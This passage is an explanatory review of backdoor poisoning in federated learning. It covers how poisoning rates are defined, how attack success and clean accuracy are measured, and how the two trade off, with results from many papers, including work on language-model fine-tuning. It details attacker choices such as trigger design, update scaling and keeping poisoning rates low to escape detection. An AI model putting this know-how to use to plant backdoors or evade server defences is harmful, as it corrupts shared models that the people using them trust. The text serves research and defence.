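# Poisoning rate and the trade-off between backdoor success and main-task accuracy in federated learning

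## Federated training, backdoors and what is measured

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the people or organisations who hold it. A company can improve the word suggestions on its phone keyboards without collecting what users type, and hospitals can train a shared image classifier without pooling their patients' scans. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the result to a central server, which combines the copies into one. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the approach and introduced its standard algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*.

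In federated learning, clients keep their training data private, so no one else can check it. In a backdoor attack, one or more clients train on doctored examples that teach the shared model to give the attacker's chosen output on certain inputs and behave normally on everything else. More doctored data should make the model learn this hidden rule more reliably, but it may also reduce the model's ordinary accuracy, and a visible drop would warn the people who run it. How closely the two effects appear to be linked depends heavily on what an experimenter measures and when.

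### One round of FedAvg

McMahan and colleagues called their algorithm Federated Averaging, or FedAvg. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, surveyed 14 software platforms for federated learning and found it in all of them. It works in rounds:

1. The server picks a random group of clients and sends each of them the current global model, which is a long list of numbers called weights.
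2. Each selected client splits its data into small batches. For every batch it works out which change to the weights would reduce the model's error, and takes a small step in that direction. It may go through its whole dataset several times.
3. The clients send their retrained models back.
4. The server averages these models, giving more say to clients with more data. The average is the global model for the next round.

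As a formula, step 4 is

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

where $S_t$ is the group of clients in round $t$, $w_{t+1}^{k}$ is the model that client $k$ returns, $n_k$ is the number of training samples on that client, and $n$ is the total for the group. A client with 600 of the round's 6,000 samples supplies a tenth of the new model.

McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition models that had started from different random weights, and the resulting model performed badly. When both models started from the same weights, the average did better on the full training set than either original model. FedAvg gives every client the same starting weights in each round, so averaging combines what the clients have learned, which can include what a malicious client has learned.

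Security researchers often don't weight clients by dataset size. *CrowdGuard* (Rieger, Krauß and colleagues, 2022) and *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations* (Krauß and Dmitrienko, 2023) count every client equally, because a malicious client could otherwise gain influence by overstating the size of its dataset. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark suite for backdoor attacks, found that some papers use the weighted average as their FedAvg baseline and others use the unweighted one.

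### Triggers and two kinds of poisoning

In *Federated Art Chase*, Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) trained a model across ten clients, some of them malicious, to sort hand-drawn sketches into ten classes, including circle, star and donut. On each malicious client, they took 20% of the training sketches, none of them donuts, and changed their labels to "donut". They also added a trigger to each of these sketches by whitening a fixed pattern of 32 pixels in the bottom-right corner. A model that has learned the backdoor still classifies an ordinary star correctly, but labels a star with the trigger as "donut".

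A trigger can also be something in the scene. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) mentions eyeglasses and scarves, and *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) describes a classifier that labels all purple cars as birds, even in unedited images.

The malicious clients in the sketch experiment used data poisoning, which means they changed only their data, then ran the prescribed training and submitted the resulting update. In model poisoning, a client might also change its learning rate or training objective, or enlarge its update before sending it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues introduced the term "model poisoning" and measured the difference on a next-word predictor with 80,000 participants. Bringing the backdoor to 50% accuracy took eight malicious participants with model poisoning and 400 with data poisoning. A report that 0.01% of clients were malicious therefore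 means little unless it also specifies the kind of attack.

### Scoring the attack and the model

Write $f$ for the trained model, $D$ for a test set of inputs $x$ with true labels $y$, $t$ for the attacker's target class, and $x \oplus \tau$ for an input with the trigger added. Clean accuracy, which many papers call main-task accuracy, is the percentage of ordinary test inputs that the model gets right:

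$$\text{clean accuracy} = 100 \times \frac{|\{(x,y) \in D : f(x) = y\}|}{|D|}$$

The attack success rate (ASR), or backdoor accuracy, is the percentage of triggered inputs that receive the target label, leaving out inputs that belong to the target class anyway:

$$\text{ASR} = 100 \times \frac{|\{(x,y) \in D : y \neq t,\ f(x \oplus \tau) = t\}|}{|\{(x,y) \in D : y \neq t\}|}$$

*Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) explains that target-class examples are excluded because they would inflate the score. Perifanis and Pavlidis tested on 5,000 sketches, including 500 of donuts, the target class. Classifying those 500 as donuts is correct even when the pattern is in the corner, so it isn't evidence of a backdoor. With no attack, their model classified 19 of the other 4,500 sketches as donuts when the pattern was added, an ASR of 0.42%. Counting the real donuts would have raised the same model's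 ASR to about 10%.

Some researchers further restrict which inputs count toward the ASR. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) uses only inputs that the backdoored model classified correctly before the trigger was added, which excludes mistakes unrelated to the backdoor. In *DROP*, Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025) study a backdoor with a single victim class, planes, which the model misclassifies as horses. Their ASR covers only planes, so it is not directly comparable with an ASR over nine classes.

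The 0.42% shows that the pattern has almost no effect on a clean model, but some other triggers have a large effect. Hao, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation*, optimise their triggers against a nearly finished federated model, which produces faint full-size patterns that carry features of the target class. Their average ASR on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, was 88.83%. The same triggers had an ASR of 77.39% on a model that nobody had poisoned. The poisoned training therefore accounts for about 11 points of the 88.83%, and it lowered clean accuracy by 0.71 points. Dao and colleagues also found this effect with another optimised trigger, whose ASR was as high as 60% before any poisoning began.

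Whether a trigger fools an unpoisoned model matters in studies of poisoning rate, because a trigger that does will produce a high attack success rate (ASR) at every poisoning rate, including zero. Hao and colleagues found a high ASR with only 1% of clients compromised, which led them to test the unpoisoned model.

Papers usually report the ASR of the last round. Chen and colleagues argue that this can mislead, because the backdoor often conflicts with the main task and both ASR and main-task accuracy fluctuate from round to round. They average over the last 10% of rounds and also report the spread. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* averages over the last 100 of 200 rounds. Syros and colleagues apply a stricter test, requiring the ASR to stay above a threshold in every round in which the model's clean accuracy is acceptable.

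Dao and colleagues report the average ASR over the last 30 rounds of the attack, the highest ASR in any round, and the number of rounds for which the ASR stays above 50% after the attack stops. A defence can raise the peak while lowering the average, so the peak alone can be misleading. On CIFAR-10 with plain FedAvg, a fixed-pattern attack peaked at 70.5% and averaged 58.2%. Against a defence that reverses the direction of suspicious updates, the same attack peaked at 100% but averaged 11.3%.

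An experiment can also stop too early. With half the clients malicious, the ASR in the sketch experiment rose from 27.31% at round 40 to 31.27% at round 50, and it was still rising when training ended there. Clean accuracy also depends on when it is measured. With all ten clients malicious, it fell to 95.88% at round 10 and recovered to 96.84% by round 50, so the loss shrank from 1.8 points to 0.8 points.

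### Three quantities called "poisoning rate"

Papers use "poisoning rate" or "poison ratio" for at least three things. The *local poisoning rate* is the poisoned share of one compromised client's training samples. The *malicious-client fraction* is the share of clients that hold poisoned data or that the attacker controls. The *pooled poisoned share* is the poisoned share of all clients' training samples taken together. The pooled share follows from the local rates:

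$$q = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{N}\, p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the local poisoning rate of client $k$ (zero for an honest client), and $n_k/N$ is that client's share of the samples held by all $K$ clients. If all clients have the same amount of data and all malicious clients use the same local poisoning rate, the pooled share is the fraction of clients that are malicious times that rate.

Suppose, to take an invented case, that ten clients hold 1,000 samples each and that someone reports "20% poisoning":

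| What the 20% refers to | Rest of the set-up | Poisoned samples, of 10,000 | Pooled poisoned share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local poisoning rate | One malicious client | 200 | 2% |
| Malicious-client fraction | Two malicious clients, each with a local rate of 5% | 100 | 1% |
| Pooled poisoned share | Any split between clients | 2,000 | 20% |

The amount of poison differs by a factor of twenty. Differences in how much data clients hold complicate the comparison further. If the lone malicious client held 4,000 of the 10,000 samples, a local rate of 20% would mean 800 poisoned samples and a pooled share of 8%. A server that weights all clients equally would still give that client a weight of only 1/10 in the average. Replacing $n_k/N$ with 1/10 in the formula then gives 2%, which describes the poison's weight in the average better than the 8% based on sample counts.

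The pooled share also does not show how often malicious clients take part. If a server randomly picks ten of 100 clients per round, a single malicious client takes part in one round in ten on average. It supplies about a tenth of the model in that round and nothing in the others. Chen and colleagues object that many attack papers instead put a fixed number of attackers in every round. They also consider the 20% to 50% of malicious clients in earlier studies implausible, and use 1% to 10% themselves.

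Published papers also define the poisoning rate in different ways. Hao and colleagues define their "poisoning ratio" as the share of all clients that are compromised, and vary it from 1% to 50%. In *Defending the Edge* (2025), "poisoning rates" are shares of the attacker's own local dataset, and range from 10% to 50%. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) uses "poison ratio" for a share of samples and a separate symbol for the share of affected clients.

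Other papers name the two quantities separately from the start. Rieger and colleagues use Poison Data Rate and Poisoned Model Rate, while Syros and colleagues use Data Poisoning Rate and Malicious Client Ratio. The denominator still needs checking. Syros and colleagues divide the number of poisoned samples by the number of clean ones, so 25 poisoned samples and 100 clean ones give a rate of 25%, although the poisoned samples are 20% of the total. Dao and colleagues poison 20 of the 64 samples in every batch on 10% of clients, which gives a local rate of 31% and a pooled share of about 3% if the clients hold similar amounts of data.

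A second experiment by Perifanis and Pavlidis shows that the fraction of malicious clients can be a poor predictor of the outcome. It used label flipping, a simpler attack without a trigger. The malicious clients relabelled all their circles as donuts, and the attack succeeded whenever the final model classified an ordinary circle as a donut. With three malicious clients out of ten, the success rate was 12.60%. With five, it was 0.60%, the same as with no attack. The five happened to hold only 21.4% of the federation's circles, while the three held 64.3%.

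### What a trade-off curve plots

A trade-off curve plots attack success rate (ASR) against clean accuracy as the amount of poison grows. Each point is a separately trained model, and only the poison differs between them. Many papers instead plot both scores against the poisoning rate, which gives the same information. If the two goals compete, clean accuracy falls as the ASR rises. When there is no trade-off, the curve is flat because clean accuracy stays the same, apart from noise, while the ASR climbs from its no-attack baseline towards 100%.

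Perifanis and Pavlidis report enough to draw one for their donut backdoor. The local poisoning rate on malicious clients was 20% throughout:

| Malicious clients | Their weight in FedAvg | Pooled poisoned share | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% | 0.42% | 97.64% |
| 1 of 10 | 9.8% | 2.0% | 0.73% | 97.64% |
| 3 of 10 | 34.3% | 6.8% | 21.87% | 97.34% |
| 5 of 10 | 50.1% | 10.0% | 31.27% | 97.10% |
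| 10 of 10 | 100% | 20.0% | 54.71% | 96.84% |

The curve slopes only slightly. The loss of 0.30 points with three malicious clients could be chance, because each setting was run only once and, with a test set of 5,000 images, an accuracy near 97% has a standard error of about a quarter of a point. The curve also stops halfway, because the clients trained only the last layer of the network and the backdoor took hold slowly. The table therefore doesn't show how much accuracy would be lost at an ASR of 95%.

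In ordinary centralised training, the trade-off curve can be nearly flat. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tested several simple classifiers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, its clothing counterpart. With 5% to 20% of the data poisoned, the ASR never fell below 96.67%. Clean accuracy on MNIST changed by at most 1.15 points, and the worst loss on Fashion-MNIST was 3.30 points, for a linear classifier at 20% poison. The ASR had almost no room left to rise at the lowest rate tested, so these runs cover only the end of the curve where more poison can reduce accuracy but can hardly raise the ASR. Zhao and colleagues show more of the rise in a federated setting. When they spread poisoned samples evenly over the clients of a language model, the ASR passed 70% with 2% of the pooled data poisoned and levelled off near 95% from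 6% upwards, while clean accuracy fell only marginally.

To measure the trade-off, everything except the poisoning rate must stay the same, including the training settings. On CIFAR-10, Syros and colleagues fixed the data poisoning rate at 1.25% and the share of malicious clients at 20%, then varied the learning rate, the batch size and the number of passes that clients make over their data. In the ten settings they list where the attack worked well, ASR ranged from 85.6% to 96.5% and clean accuracy from 83.0% to 89.0%. High learning rates could lower both scores at once. Two points from papers with different training settings therefore do not make a trade-off curve, even if both papers define the poisoning rate the same way.

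At the other extreme from the flat curve, every success of the label-flipping attack is also an error on the main task. When all ten clients relabelled their circles, the final model called 97.80% of ordinary circles donuts, and clean accuracy fell by 9.70 points. This is close to the expected drop, since circles make up a tenth of the test set and misclassifying 97.8% of them should lower accuracy by 9.78 points. A backdoor triggered by a corner pattern that never occurs in ordinary sketches avoids this direct loss, because the inputs the attacker wants misread are not in the clean test set. The purple cars of Bagdasaryan and colleagues fall somewhere between. Each purple car in the test set that the model calls a bird is both a success for the attacker and an error on the main task, so the direct loss of accuracy depends on how common purple cars are.

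## The poisoned share inside one client's data

Like an honest client, one that uses only data poisoning minimises a single loss, a number that measures how far the model's predictions are from the labels, averaged over the client's samples. If a share $p$ of those samples are poisoned, the average splits into two parts:

$$L_p(w) = (1-p)\,L_{\text{clean}}(w) + p\,L_{\text{backdoor}}(w)$$

Here $w$ is the model's weights, $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the average loss on the client's clean samples, $L_{\text{backdoor}}$ is the average loss on its poisoned ones, and $p$ is the local poisoning rate. In *DBA*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020) write the attacker's objective as a plain sum over poisoned and clean samples, which is equivalent because the larger group contributes more terms.

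At each step the client moves the weights against the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The gradient splits in the same way:

$$\nabla L_p(w) = (1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{clean}}(w) + p\,\nabla L_{\text{backdoor}}(w)$$

The backdoor part therefore has $p/(1-p)$ times the weight of the clean part. In a batch of 64, this factor is 0.08 with 5 poisoned samples, 0.45 with 20, and 15 with 60.

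Attackers in these experiments usually start once the model performs its main task well. The clean gradient is then close to zero, so the first steps follow the backdoor gradient almost entirely, and $p$ works like a learning rate for the backdoor. If ordinary predictions get worse as the weights move, the clean gradient grows and points back towards the old weights. Training settles where the two weighted gradients cancel.

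The effect on main-task accuracy depends on whether one set of weights can fit both clean and poisoned samples. If it can, both gradients vanish at those weights, and $p$ affects how fast the client reaches them but not how accurate the model is there. If no such weights are within reach, a higher $p$ leads to a compromise that favours the backdoor over the main task. The formula alone isn't enough to tell which case applies. *Poison to Detect* (2025), in which clients plant triggers in their own data as a detection method, similarly concludes that the effect of triggered data on clean accuracy need not be proportional to its share, or even rise steadily with it, and that no general bound exists without further assumptions about the model, the training and the data.

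Counting errors makes the two ends of the range easier to see. Suppose a task has ten equally common classes, and the attacker poisons only samples from outside the target class. Two crude models are available to the client: one that classifies everything correctly but ignores the trigger, and one that outputs the target class for every input. Their error rates on the client's own training data would be:

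| Poisoned samples per batch of 64 | Model that ignores the trigger | Model that always outputs the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 88.6% |
| 5 | 7.8% | 83.0% |
| 20 | 31.3% | 61.9% |
| 32 | 50.0% | 45.0% |
| 60 | 93.8% | 5.6% |
| 64 | 100% | 0% |

A model that has learned the real backdoor makes no errors in any row. With one poisoned sample per batch, it is barely better than a model that ignores the trigger, so there is little pressure on training to learn it. With 60, it is barely better than a model that always outputs the target. With 64, the constant model also makes no errors. Every image the client sees then has the trigger and the same label, so nothing in the data links the label to the trigger in particular. Real training minimises a loss rather than an error count, so the crossover just below one half does not predict where attacks start to fail.

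### Early experiments with mixed batches

Bagdasaryan and colleagues mixed clean and backdoor images in every batch to help the model tell the two apart and to preserve its accuracy on the main task. For backdoors based on a feature of the scene, such as green cars, 20 of the 64 images in a batch were backdoor images, a local poisoning rate of 31%. The attacker reached this rate with only 27 images of green cars, so each one appeared about seven times in every pass over the ten batches made from 640 clean images.

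For a trigger made of a fixed pixel pattern, the same researchers poisoned only 5 images in 64, but the model overfitted and labelled most inputs "bird", the target class, unless the attacker trained on 20,000 clean images. By the error count above, always answering "bird" would produce many errors at this rate. The model probably memorised a small set of clean images one by one and answered "bird" for anything new. Although the poisoned share was low, there were too few different clean images to preserve main-task accuracy. The 20,000 images were 40% of the CIFAR-10 training set, far more than the 640 that other participants had.

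Xie and colleagues varied the poisoned share in an attack that splits one trigger into pieces and gives each piece to a different malicious client. They raised the number of poisoned samples per batch of 64, starting from one and keeping the other settings fixed, on four datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet (photographs in 200 classes) and a set of loan records. They measured the global model's clean accuracy and its ASR on inputs with the whole trigger just after the last malicious client had sent its update, and again between 11 and 90 rounds later, depending on the dataset.

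Both times, the ASR first rose with the number of poisoned samples and then fell. A stronger backdoor gradient would explain the rise. Xie and colleagues attribute the fall to the malicious clients' models, which had become so inaccurate that they ruined the global model too, and a ruined model doesn't reliably respond to the backdoor trigger. Their other experiments used moderate ratios: 5 poisoned samples of 64 on CIFAR-10, 10 on the loan records, and 20 on MNIST and Tiny-ImageNet.

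With all 64 samples poisoned, the global model had to relearn its main task on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, and its accuracy returned to normal after 90 and 40 rounds, respectively. On MNIST it never recovered. It predicted the target digit for any input, so the ASR stayed at 100% while clean accuracy stayed at about 10%, which is roughly the target digit's share of the test set. A plot of ASR alone would make this look like the most successful attack, even though the trigger no longer affected the output and the backdoor therefore wasn't working.

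The damage was so severe largely because malicious clients enlarged their updates before sending them, 100-fold for the image datasets and 30-fold for the loan records. With the server's settings, a factor of 100 cancels the averaging almost exactly, so a malicious client's model nearly replaces the global one. The sweep therefore measures how the poisoned share affects a single client's model, with hardly any dilution by honest clients. It doesn't show that a fully poisoned client would ruin the global model if it sent its update at normal size.

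In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) tested different mixtures of poisoned and clean data without enlarging the attacker's update. They collected photographs of Southwest Airlines planes, which do not occur in CIFAR-10, and labelled them "truck". The attacker mixed these with ordinary CIFAR-10 images in varying proportions and trained with the same settings as the other clients. The federation had 200 clients, ten of which took part in each round. The backdoor was weak when the attacker's dataset contained too few planes, and also when it contained only planes.

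The weak result for the pure set can't come from enlarged updates. One plausible cause is that a client that trains only on planes labelled "truck" learns to predict "truck" far too often. Honest clients' updates would correct that general error and remove the backdoor with it. A client that also trains on ordinary planes would have to learn a narrower rule, which conflicts less with those updates.

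Wang and colleagues found that their attacks worked well when more than half of the malicious client's data was backdoor data, a far larger share than the 5 of 64 that Xie and colleagues used on the same CIFAR-10 images. The two studies used different backdoors, and averaging also diluted the malicious updates by different amounts. An update of normal size from one client in ten needs a stronger backdoor signal to visibly affect the average. The best local poisoning rate therefore depends partly on what happens to the update after local training.

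In the appendix to *Attack of the Tails*, Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on handwritten digits and on the sentiment of tweets. Too little backdoor data was again ineffective, but on one task pure backdoor data did slightly better than the mixtures. They suspected that this backdoor was easy to insert. It is unclear which task they meant, because the text names CIFAR-10 but the accompanying plots cover the other two. Pure backdoor data also moved the client's model further from the global model, which makes the update easier for a server to single out, so they kept mixing in clean data even where backdoor accuracy didn't require it.

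### Sweeps from 2025 and 2026

In newer experiments, the ASR also rises at low poisoning rates and levels off early, as it did for Zhao and colleagues. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) tests more closely spaced rates, from 0.5% to 10%. Its experiments were not federated, so they are comparable to one client's local training before the server averages anything. On IMDB film reviews, the ASR was already near 100% with 1% or 2% of the data poisoned. On a hate-speech dataset, it rose from zero at 0.5% to about 60% at 10%, with smaller and smaller gains beyond 5%. The minimum poisoning rate for an effective attack therefore varies at least tenfold between datasets, even with the same attack.

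Clean accuracy stayed around 90% throughout that sweep on all three datasets. This is only limited evidence that backdoors leave main-task accuracy intact, because the attack was clean-label. The attacker adds the trigger only to texts that already belong to the target class, so the poisoned texts keep their correct labels and still teach the main task. An attacker who relabels a star as a donut replaces a correct example with a contradictory one, which can reduce main-task accuracy more.

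*Defending the Edge* tests higher local rates, from 10% to 50% on CIFAR-10, with a defence switched on. Clean accuracy stayed between 89.36% and 91.47%, and the ASR never exceeded 1.47%. The ASR was lowest, at 0.94%, when half of the attacker's data was poisoned, because the heavily poisoned updates were the easiest to recognise. Since the models learned almost none of the backdoor, these runs don't show how a successful backdoor would affect clean accuracy. They are better evidence that a high local rate makes a client easier to detect.

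*FedGraph* (2026) tests poisoning rates in the fine-tuning of large language models. With plain FedAvg, a higher poisoning rate raised the average attack success rate from 38.33% to 74.83%. With the paper's defence, a higher rate also led the server to catch a larger share of the malicious clients. To avoid detection, an attacker may therefore have a reason to stay well below the rate at which clean accuracy starts to fall.

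High local rates may still occur in practice, since the holder of the data may not be the attacker. *ProtegoFed* (2026) studies honest clients that unknowingly collect poisoned text from outside sources. Most of the federation's data is clean in that setting, but most of the data on some clients may be poisoned, even though nobody chose that rate. Of the newer sweeps, the text-classification one stops at 10% and the one in *Defending the Edge* at 50%, so neither tests whether fully poisoned batches still lead to the collapse that Xie and colleagues saw.

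The results of a sweep also apply only to the training settings it used, as the runs by Syros and colleagues suggest. Lachnit and Karame (2025), in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, examined 15 prominent papers from the preceding five years. In those papers, malicious clients made from 1 to 15 passes over their data per round, while honest clients made between 1 and 5, and usually 2. The poisoned share sets the balance between the two gradients at each step, but the number and size of the steps determine how far the model's weights move, so two malicious clients with the same $p$ can send back very different models.

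Honest clients' training settings also affect how well a backdoor works. In the published version of A3FL, a strong attack that keeps adapting its trigger, the honest clients' learning rate dropped sharply just as the attack began. Lachnit and Karame reran the attack with a constant learning rate for honest clients and changed nothing else. The average backdoor accuracy after the attack fell by about 42%, although main-task accuracy also fell, by up to 9.7%. With more carefully chosen settings, they cut A3FL's backdoor accuracy by up to 20.9 percentage points, while main-task accuracy fell by 2.9 points. Honest clients that take larger steps probably undo more of the backdoor in each round, so the local poisoning rate an attacker needs depends on settings the attacker doesn't control.

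### Three backdoors in the same batch

One poisoned share can also contain several backdoors. Liu, Man and colleagues (2024), in *Act in Collusion*, studied an attacker who controls three malicious clients and gives each its own trigger and target class. When each client trained only on its own backdoor, the three backdoors interfered with one another, and usually only the latest remained effective. They therefore had each client also train on a few samples of the other two backdoors, a method they call replay.

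In their notation, "8/3" means that each batch of 64 holds 8 samples of the client's own backdoor and 3 samples of *each* of the other two, for a total of 14 poisoned samples. In the appendix, the same setting appears in reverse order, as "3/3/8". The table below converts the settings to local poisoning rates and gives the average ASR of the three backdoors. CIFAR-100 is the 100-class version of CIFAR, and GTSRB is a set of German traffic signs.

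| Own + replayed samples, of 64 | Local poisoning rate | CIFAR-10: ASR / clean accuracy | CIFAR-100: ASR / clean accuracy | GTSRB: ASR / clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0% | – / 77% | – / 72% | – / 99% |
| 4 + 1 + 1 | 9.4% | 67.9% / 74.3% | 37.0% / 53.0% | 94.0% / 98.8% |
| 4 + 2 + 2 | 12.5% | 92.9% / 72.8% | 78.7% / 53.2% | 60.8% / 98.1% |
| 8 + 3 + 3 | 21.9% | 96.9% / 73.3% | 93.1% / 52.6% | 99.3% / 98.1% |
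| 10 + 4 + 4 | 28.1% | 97.8% / 73.0% | 94.4% / 52.0% | 97.8% / 97.2% |
| 12 + 5 + 5 | 34.4% | 97.7% / 73.4% | 97.0% / 48.3% | 99.8% / 96.8% |

Some backdoors failed, which the averages don't show. At the lowest poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, two of the backdoors worked more than 90% of the time, but the third worked only 13.74% of the time. Raising the rate mainly improved the backdoors that had failed.

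Clean accuracy responds much less to the local rate. On CIFAR-10 it shows no trend, and on GTSRB it drops by 2 points over the whole range. On CIFAR-100 only the drop to 48.31% at the highest rate stands out. The first four settings lie within 1.3 points of one another, which is about the size of the noise. When Liu and colleagues averaged three runs at the 8/3 setting, clean accuracy was 53.74% instead of 52.63%, and ASR was 87.76% instead of 93.08%.

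The largest drop in clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 is from 72% without an attack to about 53% at the lowest poisoning rate. That 19-point gap hardly changes until a third of the batch is poisoned, so something other than the poisoned share must account for most of it. An obvious candidate is update scaling, which these clients also used. Timing also played a part, since clean accuracy reached 56.83% when the attacker waited ten rounds between attacks instead of two.

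The table can't show whether three backdoors cost more accuracy than one, because every row has three. A fair test would compare one backdoor with three at the same number of poisoned samples. The nearest thing in the study is a comparison with and without replay, in which 14 of the 64 samples were poisoned either way. Without replay, each client trained on its own backdoor only, and clean accuracy was lower on all three datasets:

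| Dataset | Clean accuracy with replay | Clean accuracy without replay |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 73.30% | 69.38% |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.63% | 45.01% |
| GTSRB | 98.13% | 94.70% |

Teaching each client three backdoors instead of one thus reduced the accuracy loss at the same poisoned share. Liu and colleagues found that the malicious clients' updates pointed in partly opposite directions without replay and in similar directions with it. Conflicting updates can therefore lower accuracy by several points, a loss that the local poisoning rate doesn't predict.

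Liu and colleagues also increased the number of malicious clients from 3 to 18, each with its own backdoor. With up to nine backdoors, the average attack success rate stayed close to 90% or above. With 12 and 15, it fell to around 80% and clean accuracy dropped substantially, and with 18, both collapsed. They attributed this to growing conflict among the backdoors and the model's limited capacity.

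The mixed loss suggests a simpler explanation, a shortage of clean data, which may be enough on its own. If each client kept replaying 3 samples of every other backdoor, the poisoned part of the batch grew with each backdoor added. At nine backdoors it would have taken up 32 of the 64 samples, and at 18 it would have taken up 59, leaving five clean samples for the main task. To tell this shortage from crowding among backdoors, an experimenter would have to add backdoors while keeping the number of clean samples per batch fixed.

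## Whether the backdoor takes capacity from the main task

Liu and colleagues partly blamed limited capacity when 18 backdoors ruined their model. A model has a fixed number of weights, so if a higher poisoning rate commits more of them to the backdoor, fewer remain for the main task and clean accuracy should fall. The same backdoor should also reduce a small model's accuracy more than a large one's.

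Most of the evidence suggests that a single backdoor does not take capacity from the main task, although small models learn backdoors less easily. Much of this evidence comes from centralised training, in which researchers train one model on one dataset. Only two of the studies discussed below, *Attack of the Tails* and a 2025 study of task separation, used federated training.

### Two limiting cases

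In the following hypothetical cases, a training set has 1,000 sketches in ten equally common classes, and an attacker adds a trigger to some of the 100 star sketches and relabels them "donut".

In one case, the model cannot detect the trigger at all, perhaps because its first layer blurs it away. Triggered and ordinary stars then look the same, so the model sees contradictory labels for the same kind of image. Its loss is lowest when the probability it gives to "donut" equals the share of stars with that label. Its answer is therefore whichever label is more common:

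| Relabelled stars, of 100 | Share of the whole training set | ASR on stars | Clean accuracy on stars | Clean accuracy on all classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 49 | 4.9% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 51 | 5.1% | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| 100 | 10.0% | 100% | 0% | 90% |

The ASR and the clean accuracy on stars always add up to 100%, because the model can't classify a triggered star as a donut without doing the same to an ordinary one. This trade-off is as severe as possible, but limited capacity doesn't cause it. A model with a thousand times as many weights and the same blurred input would make the same errors.

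Label flipping works the same way. But real federated training doesn't follow the majority rule exactly. In one of Perifanis and Pavlidis's runs, malicious clients relabelled most of the circles, yet the attack succeeded on only about one in eight test circles. The rule describes a single model fitted to pooled data, whereas FedAvg averages separately trained models.

In the opposite case, the model detects the trigger perfectly and can predict "donut" whenever it is present while classifying everything else normally. Like the model with the real backdoor in the earlier error count, it makes no training errors at any poisoning rate between 0 and 1, so clean accuracy and ASR can both be 100%.

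### Room for a second rule

The perfect detector needs a model that can represent both rules. Manoj and Blum (2021) worked out when such a model exists in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*. They analyse centralised training with two classes, where the learner picks a classifier with the fewest errors on its training data. The attacker adds triggered examples of one class, labelled as the other. The attack counts as successful only if some available classifier fits all the clean and poisoned training data without error, and the learner's choice then gives the target label to nearly all triggered test inputs.

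Their central quantity is *memorisation capacity*, which measures how much a family of models can learn on top of the main task. Let $h^*$ be the true classifier, and let $X_1, \dots, X_k$ be separate sets of inputs. Assign one of the two labels, $b_i$, to each set. The family can memorise the sets if, for every possible assignment, it contains a classifier $h$ with

$$h(x) = b_i \ \text{ for all } x \in X_i, \qquad \Pr_{x \sim D}[h(x) = h^*(x)] = 1$$

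where $D$ is the distribution of ordinary data. The memorisation capacity is the largest $k$ for which this is possible. The sets must have probability zero in ordinary data, because otherwise some assignment would contradict the true labels there. Triggered images meet this condition if the trigger never occurs naturally.

In one of their examples, the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the true label switches $s$ times along the line. The learner can use any function with up to $d$ switches. An isolated exception takes two extra switches, one on each side, so the memorisation capacity is at least $(d-s)/2$, rounded down. If the true label switches once and the learner can use functions with up to five switches, there is room for two exceptions.

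A linear classifier's memorisation capacity comes from directions in which ordinary data don't vary. Pixels that are black in every ordinary image of a digit would provide such directions. If inputs have $d$ coordinates but ordinary data occupy only an $s$-dimensional subspace, the capacity is at least $d-s$. If ordinary data fill a whole convex region, linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin have a capacity of zero.

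Manoj and Blum prove that the attack is possible exactly when the capacity, counted over sets of triggered inputs, is at least one. A capacity of $k$ is enough for $k$ simultaneous backdoors with different triggers. The required capacity therefore grows with the number of backdoors, not with the number of poisoned samples, so one trigger tied to one label needs the same capacity with 50 poisoned examples as with 5,000. This makes Liu and colleagues' explanation more plausible for 18 backdoors than for a single backdoor with a higher poisoning rate.

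The number of poisoned samples that guarantees success also doesn't depend on how much clean data the learner has, so the poisoned share can be tiny if there is enough clean data. But the number is higher for richer families of models, so the guarantee doesn't explain why large networks would learn a backdoor from *fewer* samples.

A model with zero capacity might still learn the trigger by making errors on clean data, because the definition of success requires an error-free fit. Manoj and Blum also show that limiting a linear classifier's weights can reduce its capacity to zero. If the trigger moves inputs by no more than the margin, the gap between the clean data and the best boundary, then with enough clean and poisoned samples no classifier within the limit can fit all of them with the required margin. In such models, the backdoor and the main task compete. Large neural networks can fit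 even randomly labelled images, so they probably have room for the backdoor as well.

### How far the trigger moves the input

Having room for both rules doesn't guarantee that clean accuracy survives, because some ordinary inputs may resemble triggered ones. Wang, Xian and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, put bounds on the resulting errors. Their analysis is also centralised and has two classes, 0 and 1. The attacker shifts a share $p$ of the training inputs by a fixed trigger $\eta$ and labels them 0. For a loss that changes in proportion to the prediction, and a trigger that isn't too short along the direction separating the classes, the bounds simplify to

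$$R_{\text{clean}} \le \frac{R_{\text{mix}} + C\,T}{1-p}, \qquad R_{\text{backdoor}} \le \frac{R_{\text{mix}} + C\,T}{p}$$

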